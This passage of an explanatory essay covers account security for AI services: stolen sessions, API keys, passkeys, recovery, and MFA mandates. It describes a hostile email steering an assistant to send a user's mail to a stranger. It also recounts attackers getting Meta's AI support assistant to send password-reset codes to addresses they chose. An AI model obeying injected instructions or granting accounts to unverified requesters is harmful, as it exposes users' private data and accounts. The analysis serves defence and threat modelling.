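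Some criminals already work from inside the victim's browser. *AmnesiaStealer* (Xhaflaire, 2026) describes Mac malware that can give its operator live, hidden control of the browser. The operator fetches that component only when he wants it, according to The Hacker News' *AmnesiaStealer Hijacks Chromium Sessions to Give Attackers Live Browser Control on macOS* (2026). The rest of the malware does the usual collecting of passwords, notes and cookies. Working through a victim's browser takes more effort than loading a stolen cookie, and is possible only while the computer is on and infected. DBSC should therefore hinder the bulk resale of old tokens much more than it hinders a spy who wants one person's conversations.

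With single sign-on, an identity provider usually doesn't ask for a password again if the user is already signed in. Malware with brief access to the user's computer could therefore open a new session at the AI service, tied to a key that the criminal can take away. Google is extending DBSC so that the sessions at the identity provider and the AI service depend on the same key. DBSC covers only browser cookies, so it doesn't protect the tokens that tools such as Claude Code keep in files.

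### A fresh check before sensitive actions

In a message to the W3C working group responsible for DBSC, Walton (2025) asked why a site would not ask for a second factor again before a high-value action, such as moving money. Many sites do this. An AI service could ask for a passkey before the user creates an API key, connects a mailbox, exports her data, raises a spending limit or changes her email address. A thief with only a copied token would fail these checks, and the user would rarely encounter them.

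The approach suits a bank better than a chat assistant. A bank can hold a transfer until the customer confirms it, but a thief who wants a user's conversations only has to scroll through them. Asking for a passkey each time the user opened an old chat would make the history tiresome to use. The check can also fail if malware controls the user's browser, since the malware can wait until the user has passed the check and then act.

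### API keys

MFA protects the page where a developer creates an API key, but not the use of that key. A program that answers customers' questions overnight can't approve a login on a phone, so it sends its key with each request, and the AI service checks that the key is valid and the account has credit. Keys often work until somebody cancels them, and developers tend to leave them in code and settings files. Okta found working keys in plain text.

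Since the service can't ask for a second factor, the owner has to limit what a stolen key can do. Kirk recommends spending caps, narrow scopes and a list of permitted internet addresses.

A spending cap limits the bill but doesn't protect privacy. If a small firm usually spends $400 a month and sets a cap of $600, a thief can't run up a five-figure bill like the one the software architect in Okta's report received. But the thief can reach the cap in an afternoon, and the firm's own program then stops working until somebody raises it.

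A narrow scope limits an API key to one job, such as sending text to a single model. Someone who steals the key can still do that job but can't use the key to reach stored files or account settings. The developer has to create more keys and change them when a program gains a new function.

An address limit lets the key work only from approved network addresses, such as those of the firm's own servers. This suits a program that always runs in the same place, but is impractical for a developer who works while travelling. It also won't stop an attacker who has broken into one of the permitted servers. Organisations can restrict session tokens in the same way, though staff at home then usually have to connect through the office network first.

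### When hostile content steers the assistant

None of these identity checks would stop the hostile email with instructions for the office manager's assistant to send her recent mail to a stranger, because the assistant acts through her own sign-in and a connector she approved. Tying her session to her laptop would not help either, because the session is already on that laptop.

Giving the agent its own limited permissions would help more. Connectors now often act with much of the user's authority. The mail provider could instead give the agent a separate credential, which might let it read mail for an hour and reply to people the user has written to before, but not create forwarding rules or open messages that contain sign-in codes. The provider's ordinary software would enforce these limits, so they would hold even if hostile text misled the model. The log would also show which actions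 were the agent's, and the user could cancel its access without signing out. The same limits would restrict a thief who took over the user's AI account and tried to reach her mail through it.

These limits require more setup and lead to more refusals. An agent that can't open messages containing codes can't finish registering her for a conference. The permission also controls only which actions the agent may take, not whose instructions it follows. If the agent may reply to suppliers, a hostile email may still get it to send one of them false or private information. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode relies on similar limits outside the model. Mascellino reports Willison's view that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT can't fully block a determined attempt to steal data when the mode is off.

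Keeping sign-in codes and reset links away from the agent is especially worthwhile, since they can open the user's accounts on other sites.

### Account recovery as a second way in

People lose phones, forget passwords and abandon old email addresses, so a service needs a way to let them back in without the usual proof. Account recovery is therefore a second way to sign in, and an attacker will use it if it is easier than the first. A passkey adds little protection if an attacker can persuade a support agent to remove it by posing as a distressed user.

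Account recovery is hard to tighten because the people who fail its checks are often honest users. Suppose a service receives 10,000 recovery requests a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its checks refuse 5% of the honest requests and let through 2% of the fraudulent ones, so 495 owners stay locked out and attackers steal two accounts. Stricter checks might halve the thefts but refuse twice as many owners, which would prevent one theft a day and lock out another 495 people.

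Companies can partly avoid this choice by offering stricter recovery to users who want it, as OpenAI does. Meta tried to improve recovery with AI. Its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that the relative success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% that year in the United States and Canada. The next stage of the same effort led to one of the clearest AI product failures of 2026.

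### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026, Meta began releasing an AI support assistant worldwide on Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2026). On Facebook, the assistant could reset passwords and change privacy and profile settings, and Meta planned to let it do similar things on Instagram. Meta had also begun offering it to some people in the United States and Canada who couldn't sign in. Meta promised in the announcement to test its new AI systems rigorously, in a passage mainly about content moderation.

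On the last weekend of May, instructions for using the assistant to steal Instagram accounts spread on Telegram. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, describes a video from pro-Iranian hackers in which someone asked the assistant to link another person's account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a code that allowed a password reset. The attacker had also made his connection appear to come from near the owner's home.

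Attackers stole the dormant Obama White House account and the account of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, and posted pro-Iranian messages from both. They also took short usernames, which they said could be resold for more than half a million dollars in total. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the flaw, also lists the cosmetics chain Sephora among the victims. Users who had lost their accounts told 404 Media they had no way to reach a human.

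Willison (2026), in *1st June 2026*, thought the method hardly counted as prompt injection. The attackers openly asked the assistant for something it had the power to grant.

Meta gave its fuller account in letters to state authorities. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), sent to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June, maintains that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It attributes the problem to a bug in "a separate code path", which failed to check that the email address in a request matched the one on the account. When someone gave a different address, the system sent the reset link there. In the attackers' slightly different version, the assistant first attached the new address to the account, but in both versions the attacker chose where the proof of ownership was sent.

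The attacks had gone on for longer than one weekend. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 17 April as the date of the breach and 31 May, 44 days later, as the date of discovery, with 20,225 people affected. Internal Meta documents that Isaac and Tan (2026) saw for *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* give a larger total of about 34,000 affected accounts, of which hackers breached 20,000 and changed the usernames of more than 3,500.

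The figure of roughly 20,000 is probably a little high. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta calls its count of 37 users in that state an upper bound, because the real owners may have made some of the resets. Meta doesn't know what information the attackers viewed, but they could have read direct messages and seen birth dates, contact details and linked accounts.

The hackers told their Telegram followers that the method failed on accounts with MFA. KrebsOnSecurity concluded that even texted codes, the weakest kind Instagram offers, would probably have stopped it. Meta agrees that an attacker could sign in after a reset only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reported that attackers could still request resets on protected accounts. These statements are consistent if the reset gave attackers a new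 password but not the second factor. Some of the 14,000 accounts that hackers affected but did not breach might have been protected this way, though neither Meta nor Isaac and Tan explain the difference.

Meta's official count can't be used to measure how much MFA helped, because it includes only accounts that didn't have it. The way the reset worked is better evidence, and the attackers and Meta agree on it.

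Meta says it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the attacks. It then made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity before signing in. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* says takeovers reportedly continued after the company announced a fix. Meta promised to add the missing check before bringing the tool back and to review similar recovery systems. According to the internal documents, it paused only one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram passwords, and left its other products on.

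### A threat model for the support assistant

A threat model of this feature should begin with what the assistant could do. Meta built it to help people with their accounts, but it could send reset links, which give control of an account to whoever receives them. The assistant could therefore in effect transfer any Instagram account that lacked a second factor.

The team should then consider who could use that power. The tool was for people who were locked out, so it had to be available to anyone without signing in. The attackers offered a username, which is public, and perhaps a plausible location, which is easy to fake. Neither proves that someone owns the account. In STRIDE terms, the threat is spoofing, which leads to elevation of privilege.

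The trust boundary lay between the conversation and the system that changes passwords. Ordinary software at that boundary should have compared the address with the one on file and refused the request if they differed, however persuasive the user was. Telling the model to verify addresses would have been a poor substitute. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, compares support bots with human staff, who are also eager to help and open to persuasion.

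In a safer design, the assistant would pass on only the account name, and the software would send the link to the address already on file. Nothing an attacker told the model could then change where the link went. Ordinary "forgot password" forms usually work this way.

Meta's spokesman told the New York Times that the failure "wasn't due to the AI agent itself". That is a fair description of the bug, since a web form with the same missing check would have been just as vulnerable. But Meta gave the assistant the power to reset passwords, and should not have released it before finding out what would stop a stranger from resetting someone else's. A tester could have asked for a reset to be sent to an unknown address and seen whether the system refused. A missing check in ordinary software usually shows up on the first attempt, whereas testing a model's resistance to persuasion can take hundreds.

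Owners who have also lost access to their email address need another way to recover their accounts. The service could ask for stronger proof, notify every old address and device, and wait several days so that the real owner can object. Meta's assistant was meant to remove this kind of delay.

The threat model should also cover how the second factor is set up and replaced. Meta's *Customer support* page lists setting up two-factor authentication among the assistant's tasks. If a support tool accepts the same evidence for registering a new phone as for resetting a password, an attacker with that evidence can do both in one conversation, and MFA will no longer protect the account.

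### Attacks and controls

In the table, "stops" means the control defeats the attack in its usual form, and "limits" means it makes the attack less likely or less harmful. The infostealer column covers cases where the malware took session tokens, and the recovery column covers cases where the attacker can reset the password but not the second factor.

| Control | Password reuse | Relay phishing | Infostealer | Key leak | Recovery fraud | Prompt injection |
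|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texted or app code | Stops | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops, unless the attacker also phishes the code | No effect |
| Passkey, with weaker methods off | Stops | Stops | No effect | No effect | Stops | No effect |
| Shorter sessions | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | Limits | No effect |
| Device-bound session | No effect | No effect | Stops use on other machines | No effect | No effect | No effect |
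| Alerts and session lists | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits, if they cover usage | Limits | No effect |
| Fresh passkey check before sensitive actions | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | Limits | Limits |
| Caps, scopes and address limits on keys | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits | No effect | No effect |
| Reset links only to contact details on file | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops, unless the attacker controls those too | No effect |
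| Separate, narrow permission for an agent | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | Limits | Limits |

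## Who should be required to use stronger sign-in?

A passkey stops relay phishing only if the account no longer accepts weaker sign-in methods. AI companies mostly let users or their employers decide whether to turn those methods off. In 2026 OpenAI made this compulsory for one small group, the vetted security researchers who use its most permissive models. Whether AI companies should require it more widely depends on how many account thefts that would prevent and how many legitimate users it would lock out.

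### What each service offers

OpenAI uses one MFA setting for both ChatGPT and the developer platform. It first offers the most secure method a user has set up, but the user can choose any of the others, and so can a criminal relaying the sign-in. Similarly, a new passkey becomes the default way to sign in, but "Try another method" still leads to the password, according to OpenAI's help page on passkeys. Turning on MFA also leaves existing sessions running, so a thief with a copied token stays signed in until the user ends those sessions.

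Claude users have no passwords and log in with a Google account or an emailed link, according to Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account*. Developers have the same two choices, according to Anthropic's *Log in to your Console account*. TechCrunch's August 2026 guide, republished by Ammon News as *How to tell if your AI platforms' accounts have been hacked* (2026), reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity offer MFA and Claude does not.

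This design leaves no password to reuse or leak, but it makes a Claude account only about as safe as the inbox or Google account behind it. The office manager's Claude account gets much of the benefit if she protects her mailbox with a passkey. But if her mailbox has an old password that she also used on a shopping site, anyone who buys that password can read her mail, request a link and open Claude. GitHub's *About mandatory two-factor authentication* gives a similar reason for not counting an emailed check as a second factor. Someone who controls the inbox can reset the password and also pass the check.

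Even a well-protected mailbox may not be enough. If a user requests Anthropic's sign-in link on one device and opens it on another, she gets a code to type into the first device. A fake Claude page could ask her for that code, much as other fake pages ask for codes sent by text.

Gemini uses Google accounts, so its protection depends on how the user has set up Google's two-step verification, which allows passkeys but also much weaker methods. Perplexity can email users a six-digit code to sign in. Unlike ChatGPT and Claude, it doesn't show users which devices are signed in, though they can end every session at once.

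| | ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer platform | Claude and its Console | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own MFA | Yes, optional | No | Google's two-step verification |
| Passkeys | Yes | Only through the Google or email account | Yes |
| SSO for organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can an administrator require MFA? | Only through SSO | Only through SSO | Yes, on business accounts |

The last row matters most to small firms. OpenAI states that administrators cannot enforce MFA for a ChatGPT workspace or a developer organisation. A large company can work around this by having staff sign in through its own identity provider, which can require a passkey. A ten-person firm without an identity provider can only ask its staff to turn MFA on. Anthropic lets Enterprise customers require SSO, and a company that proves it owns its email domain can also set up SSO for the Console.

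Even employers that have an identity provider may find it hard to remove weaker sign-in methods. Until recently, people with Microsoft business accounts had to register a method such as a texted code before they could add a passkey. Microsoft began removing that step in November 2026 and expects to finish the first phase by early January.

### Advanced Account Security

On 30 April 2026, OpenAI released a setting that removes the weaker methods. In OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), the company recommends it to people at higher risk, such as journalists, elected officials and dissidents. It is open to others too, and The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key* reports that this includes people who don't pay. The help page, OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, gives the current terms:

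| | Ordinary account with MFA | Advanced Account Security |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Any method the user has set up | Passkeys or security keys only |
| Number of methods | One is enough | At least two, one of which must work across devices |
| After losing every method | Support checks the user's identity, then provides a single login by email | The user enters a recovery key and waits 48 hours |
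| Existing sessions | Continue | End when the user enrols |
| Later sessions | Normal length | Shorter |
| Use of chats for training | The user chooses | None |

The strict recovery rules block the method attackers used on Instagram, where a support assistant could hand over an account. OpenAI's support staff can explain the options but can't reset a password or add a sign-in method. Instead, users save single-use recovery keys during setup. If someone steals one, the 48-hour wait gives the owner a chance to notice and replace the keys, which cancels the old ones. An owner who loses every passkey, security key and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

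OpenAI doesn't say in either document how long the shorter sessions last, so outsiders can't tell how much they reduce the value of a stolen token.

The training exclusion does nothing to prevent account takeover. Ordinary users can already opt out of training, so it mainly saves them from finding another setting. But it gives OpenAI a reason not to require the whole package for everyone, because the company could then no longer train on their conversations. OpenAI could avoid this by separating the training exclusion from the stronger sign-in.

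A user can turn Advanced Account Security off, and passwords, texted codes and email recovery then work again. The Next Web is therefore wrong to describe the loss of password sign-in as permanent. OpenAI says only that it "may" ask for a secure sign-in before a user turns the feature off. It should always ask, because otherwise a thief with a copied session could switch the account back to the weaker methods.

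### The rule for vetted security researchers

Trusted Access for Cyber is OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems. Members get models that refuse fewer requests about hacking, since a request to find a flaw for a client can look much like a request from a criminal. In April 2026, OpenAI planned to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By May it had different levels of access, including one for most defensive work and a more permissive one for specialised jobs such as authorised break-in tests, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

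The identity company Persona verifies applicants using a government identity document and other checks. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* points out that this is a separate control from sign-in. The identity check links a real person to the account once, and the passkey protects that account at each later login. Anthropic's identity checks, covered in PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026), don't replace stronger sign-in either, because a user who passes still signs in through Google or an emailed link.

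OpenAI tightened the sign-in rule in two steps. From 1 June, individual members who used the most capable and permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, which they could do with synced passkeys. In July OpenAI announced that from 1 September individual members would need a hardware-backed passkey, which nobody can copy remotely. Members who don't comply keep ChatGPT but return to standard model access.

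That penalty is sensible because a researcher who loses a security key while travelling would lose some specialised abilities for a while but keep access to years of conversations.

Organisations can instead attest that their staff use phishing-resistant authentication as part of single sign-on. This suits a company that already issues security keys and cancels them when people leave. But an attestation doesn't show that the company has turned off every weaker method. Yubico (2026), which makes the YubiKey security keys that OpenAI promotes, says the September rule covers "all" members. Biometric Update and the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, say it covers only individuals.

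Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* makes the most detailed case against the rule, and its objection about automation is a good one. If every request from a program required a person to touch a key, unattended programs would stop working. If only the first sign-in required it, a thief could still steal the session or API key afterwards. Forrester calls the second problem unique to OpenAI, but the stolen Claude sessions involved the same weakness.

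Forrester also notes that companies must buy and replace keys, that people with limited dexterity or vision may struggle to use them, and that keys are hard to get in some countries. OpenAI has partly addressed the availability problem. It first offered discounted YubiKeys in the United States, Britain and the European Economic Area, and Yubico added ten countries in September, including Egypt, Mexico and Japan. Members can also use compatible keys from other makers.

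The firm would prefer passkeys held in software, with a secure way to sync them and continuous checks on the user's behaviour. That would be more convenient for users, but an attacker could again reach the passkeys through the user's cloud account. The hardware requirement seems justified for people whose accounts can be used to help break into computers.

According to Forrester, members must register one hardware key, but their second method can be a software passkey. If OpenAI grants the same model access after a sign-in with the passkey, attackers will target the passkey, which could undermine the hardware key requirement.

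### What happened when GitHub and Google required it

The most useful published results from a mandate come from GitHub, which began requiring two-factor authentication (2FA), a form of MFA, in March 2023. It chose accounts based on what their owners had done, such as publishing software for others or running an important project. Each person had 45 days to enrol and a further seven-day grace period before GitHub locked them out of the site until they set up a second factor.

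GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors required to use 2FA in 2023 had enrolled by April 2024. Adoption among all active contributors rose by 54%. Requests for help with 2FA fell by a third, though GitHub had expected them to rise. The company attributes this to its redesigned setup and its work on account recovery. It had also made people more likely to register a second method, so they could still get into their accounts after losing a device.

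Twenty-eight days after users set up multi-factor authentication, GitHub asked them to confirm that their sign-in methods still worked. It says this check helped 25% of users fix a mistake or replace something they had lost. Its wording doesn't make clear whether that means 25% of everyone who enrolled or 25% of those with a problem. If it means everyone, a similar mandate without the check could have locked out many people.

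GitHub doesn't report how many people permanently lost their accounts or how many takeovers the rule prevented. The 5% who hadn't enrolled may include people who had stopped using GitHub. Developers are unusually comfortable with authenticator apps. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in the spring of 2026, according to The Next Web, so if one in 20 failed to enrol, about 45 million people would lose access.

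GitHub also accepted fairly weak methods. It still allows codes sent by text message, although their share fell by almost 25% in a year. It recommends an authenticator app as the main method and treats passkeys as backups, because passkeys are easy to lose and don't sync widely enough. GitHub's mandate therefore shows that a service can get most developers to use a second factor, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if a service accepted only passkeys.

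By February 2022, Google had turned on two-step verification for more than 150 million users and required it for over 2 million people with YouTube channels. *Making you safer with 2SV* (2022), by Kim, Google's director of account security, reports a 50% decrease in compromised accounts among those users. According to 9to5Google, the comparison was with people who were not enrolled.

HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022) explains that Google started with accounts that already had suitable settings. The owners of those accounts had probably kept their contact details up to date, and may have been more careful in other ways. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* reports that Google didn't disclose how many accounts were compromised.

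Google's 50% is much lower than the 99.22% that Microsoft estimated for business accounts. One likely reason is that Google already challenged suspicious sign-ins on accounts without two-step verification, so the new requirement had fewer attacks left to stop. An AI company with similar checks should expect a benefit closer to Google's, at least if it accepts texted codes. The benefit could be much larger for a service that checks only the password.

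Google told Fortune (2021) that it expected to eventually require two-step verification for everyone. In the meantime, it enrolled users who were ready and required it only of YouTube creators, whose channels reach other people.

### Should everyone have to use it?

The main argument for requiring stronger sign-in is that people rarely change their security settings. The Next Web predicts that the vast majority of ChatGPT users will never turn on Advanced Account Security, and OpenAI's announcement gave no target for how many should. The people most at risk are more likely to turn it on, but many won't know they are at risk until someone takes over their account.

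Account theft also harms people other than the owner. A criminal can use a stolen account to write malware, read messages that other people sent to a connected mailbox, or change an employer's code. Owners put up with the inconvenience of MFA but receive only part of the benefit, so they tend to choose less protection than everyone else would like. This argument is much weaker for an account that can only chat.

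Employers have required their staff to use stronger sign-in. Google gave security keys to all 85,000 of its employees in 2017 and later reported no successful phishing attacks on their accounts, according to The Next Web. But an employer can recognise an employee who has lost a key and hand them a replacement, which a consumer service can't do.

The most serious objection to requiring MFA for consumers is that some will be locked out of their accounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that thieves take 4,000 of a service's 1 million accounts each year and that compulsory MFA halves this, as in Google's comparison. If 1% of users permanently lose access, the rule prevents 2,000 thefts and causes 10,000 lockouts, so it does more good than harm only if a typical theft is more than five times as bad as a typical lockout. If better recovery cuts the lockouts to 2,000, a typical theft need only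 be worse than a typical lockout. Measures against lockout, such as GitHub's 28-day check-up, can therefore matter as much to the case for a mandate as the strength of the sign-in method.

A locked-out user can sometimes start again. GitHub requires a unique email address for each account, so it lets people detach their address from an account they can't recover and use it for a new one (*Raising the bar for software security*, 2023). This works fairly well for a programmer whose public code is still visible, but someone who has kept two years of medical questions in a chat history would lose that history.

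Hardware keys are too expensive to require for everyone. A pair costs $126 at retail and $68 with OpenAI's discount. At the discounted price, a pair for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would cost about $61 billion. Passkeys on a phone or laptop cost the user nothing extra. The FIDO Alliance counts three billion passkeys in use, but one person can have a dozen, so that figure doesn't show how many people could meet a requirement to use one.

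Some people have no suitable device. GitHub acknowledges that the industry still needs to help users who have no phone or can't control the software on the computer they use. People without a phone can run an authenticator program on an ordinary computer, but this doesn't help those who can't control its software. GitHub also disallows texted codes in regions where too few messages arrive.

Someone using a shared computer, such as one in a library, can scan a QR code and sign in with the passkey on her own phone. But if family members share a phone and its PIN, the passkey shows only that one of them unlocked it. A controlling partner who knows the PIN can sign in to the others' accounts, even if the passkey keeps out criminals abroad.

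These objections count against a single strict rule for everyone, but they are much weaker against requiring a second factor and letting users choose from several options, which is roughly what GitHub did.

### Requirements that rise with what an account can do

OpenAI sets out a middle position in its cybersecurity action plan, where the vetting and security requirements increase with the power or permissiveness of the model. GitHub's choice of accounts follows the same idea, since a person who publishes widely used software can harm far more people than someone who only reads it. Applied to AI accounts generally, the rule might look like this:

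| What the account can do | Minimum sign-in |
|---|---|
| Chat, with no connected services and no way to run up a bill | A password or emailed link, with extra checks on suspicious sign-ins |
| Read a mailbox or private files, or spend up to a modest cap | Any second factor, with a passkey offered first |
| Send messages, pay, change an employer's code, or spend without a cap | A passkey, with weaker methods off |
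| Use models reserved for vetted people | A hardware-backed passkey |

A user would move up a sign-in level only when she asked for a new ability. When she connects her mailbox, the service can explain why this requires a passkey, and she can decline and keep chatting. If she fails or abandons the setup, she doesn't get the new feature but keeps her account, as with OpenAI's September rule.

OpenAI now applies its principle to models with unusual hacking ability, but not to an account's other capabilities. Its help pages describe MFA as optional for other users and mention no exception for those who have connected a mailbox or a bank. An agent that can make payments and send email can do a lot of damage even with an ordinary model. Counting connected services as part of the account's power would be more consistent.

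Companies would have to reassess which accounts need stronger sign-in whenever their products change. Dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, so employees can gain an agent without opting in, which leaves no opt-in step where the service could require a passkey. The company would have to introduce the requirement before turning on the feature, preferably with something like GitHub's 45 days of notice.

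An account's capabilities are also a poor guide to how private its contents are. A dissident's free account may have no connectors and still contain names that a government badly wants. The service can't easily identify such people, and shouldn't have to investigate its users' politics to try. Optional stronger sign-in is probably right for them, though the service could offer it to everyone at sign-up instead of leaving it in a menu.

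Employers' sign-in rules won't cover every powerful account. GitHub requires 2FA on a person's GitHub account even if her company already has SSO with 2FA, because the company's login doesn't protect her own projects and settings. A personal AI account can also put an employer's code at risk, since a programmer can connect her own ChatGPT account to that code and the employer's sign-in rules may not apply to the account. If the AI service required stronger sign-in for anyone using the code connector, that requirement would apply to her whether or not her employer's rules did.

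Programs need different treatment from people. When GitHub locks an account because its owner hasn't enrolled in multi-factor authentication, existing access tokens keep working so that automated jobs don't break, but the owner can't create new ones. AI services could do the same with API keys, though any key already stolen would keep working too.

OpenAI's present arrangement may be weakest for small businesses. A small business can give every employee an agent with access to company files, but its administrator can't require MFA without setting up SSO. Advanced Account Security isn't available for accounts on an email domain that a company has verified and claimed, and its availability for other business accounts depends on how OpenAI has configured them. In April OpenAI said it expected to extend this work to enterprise customers. Letting every administrator require MFA would be an easier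 first step, and it would let each business decide how much inconvenience its staff can put up with.
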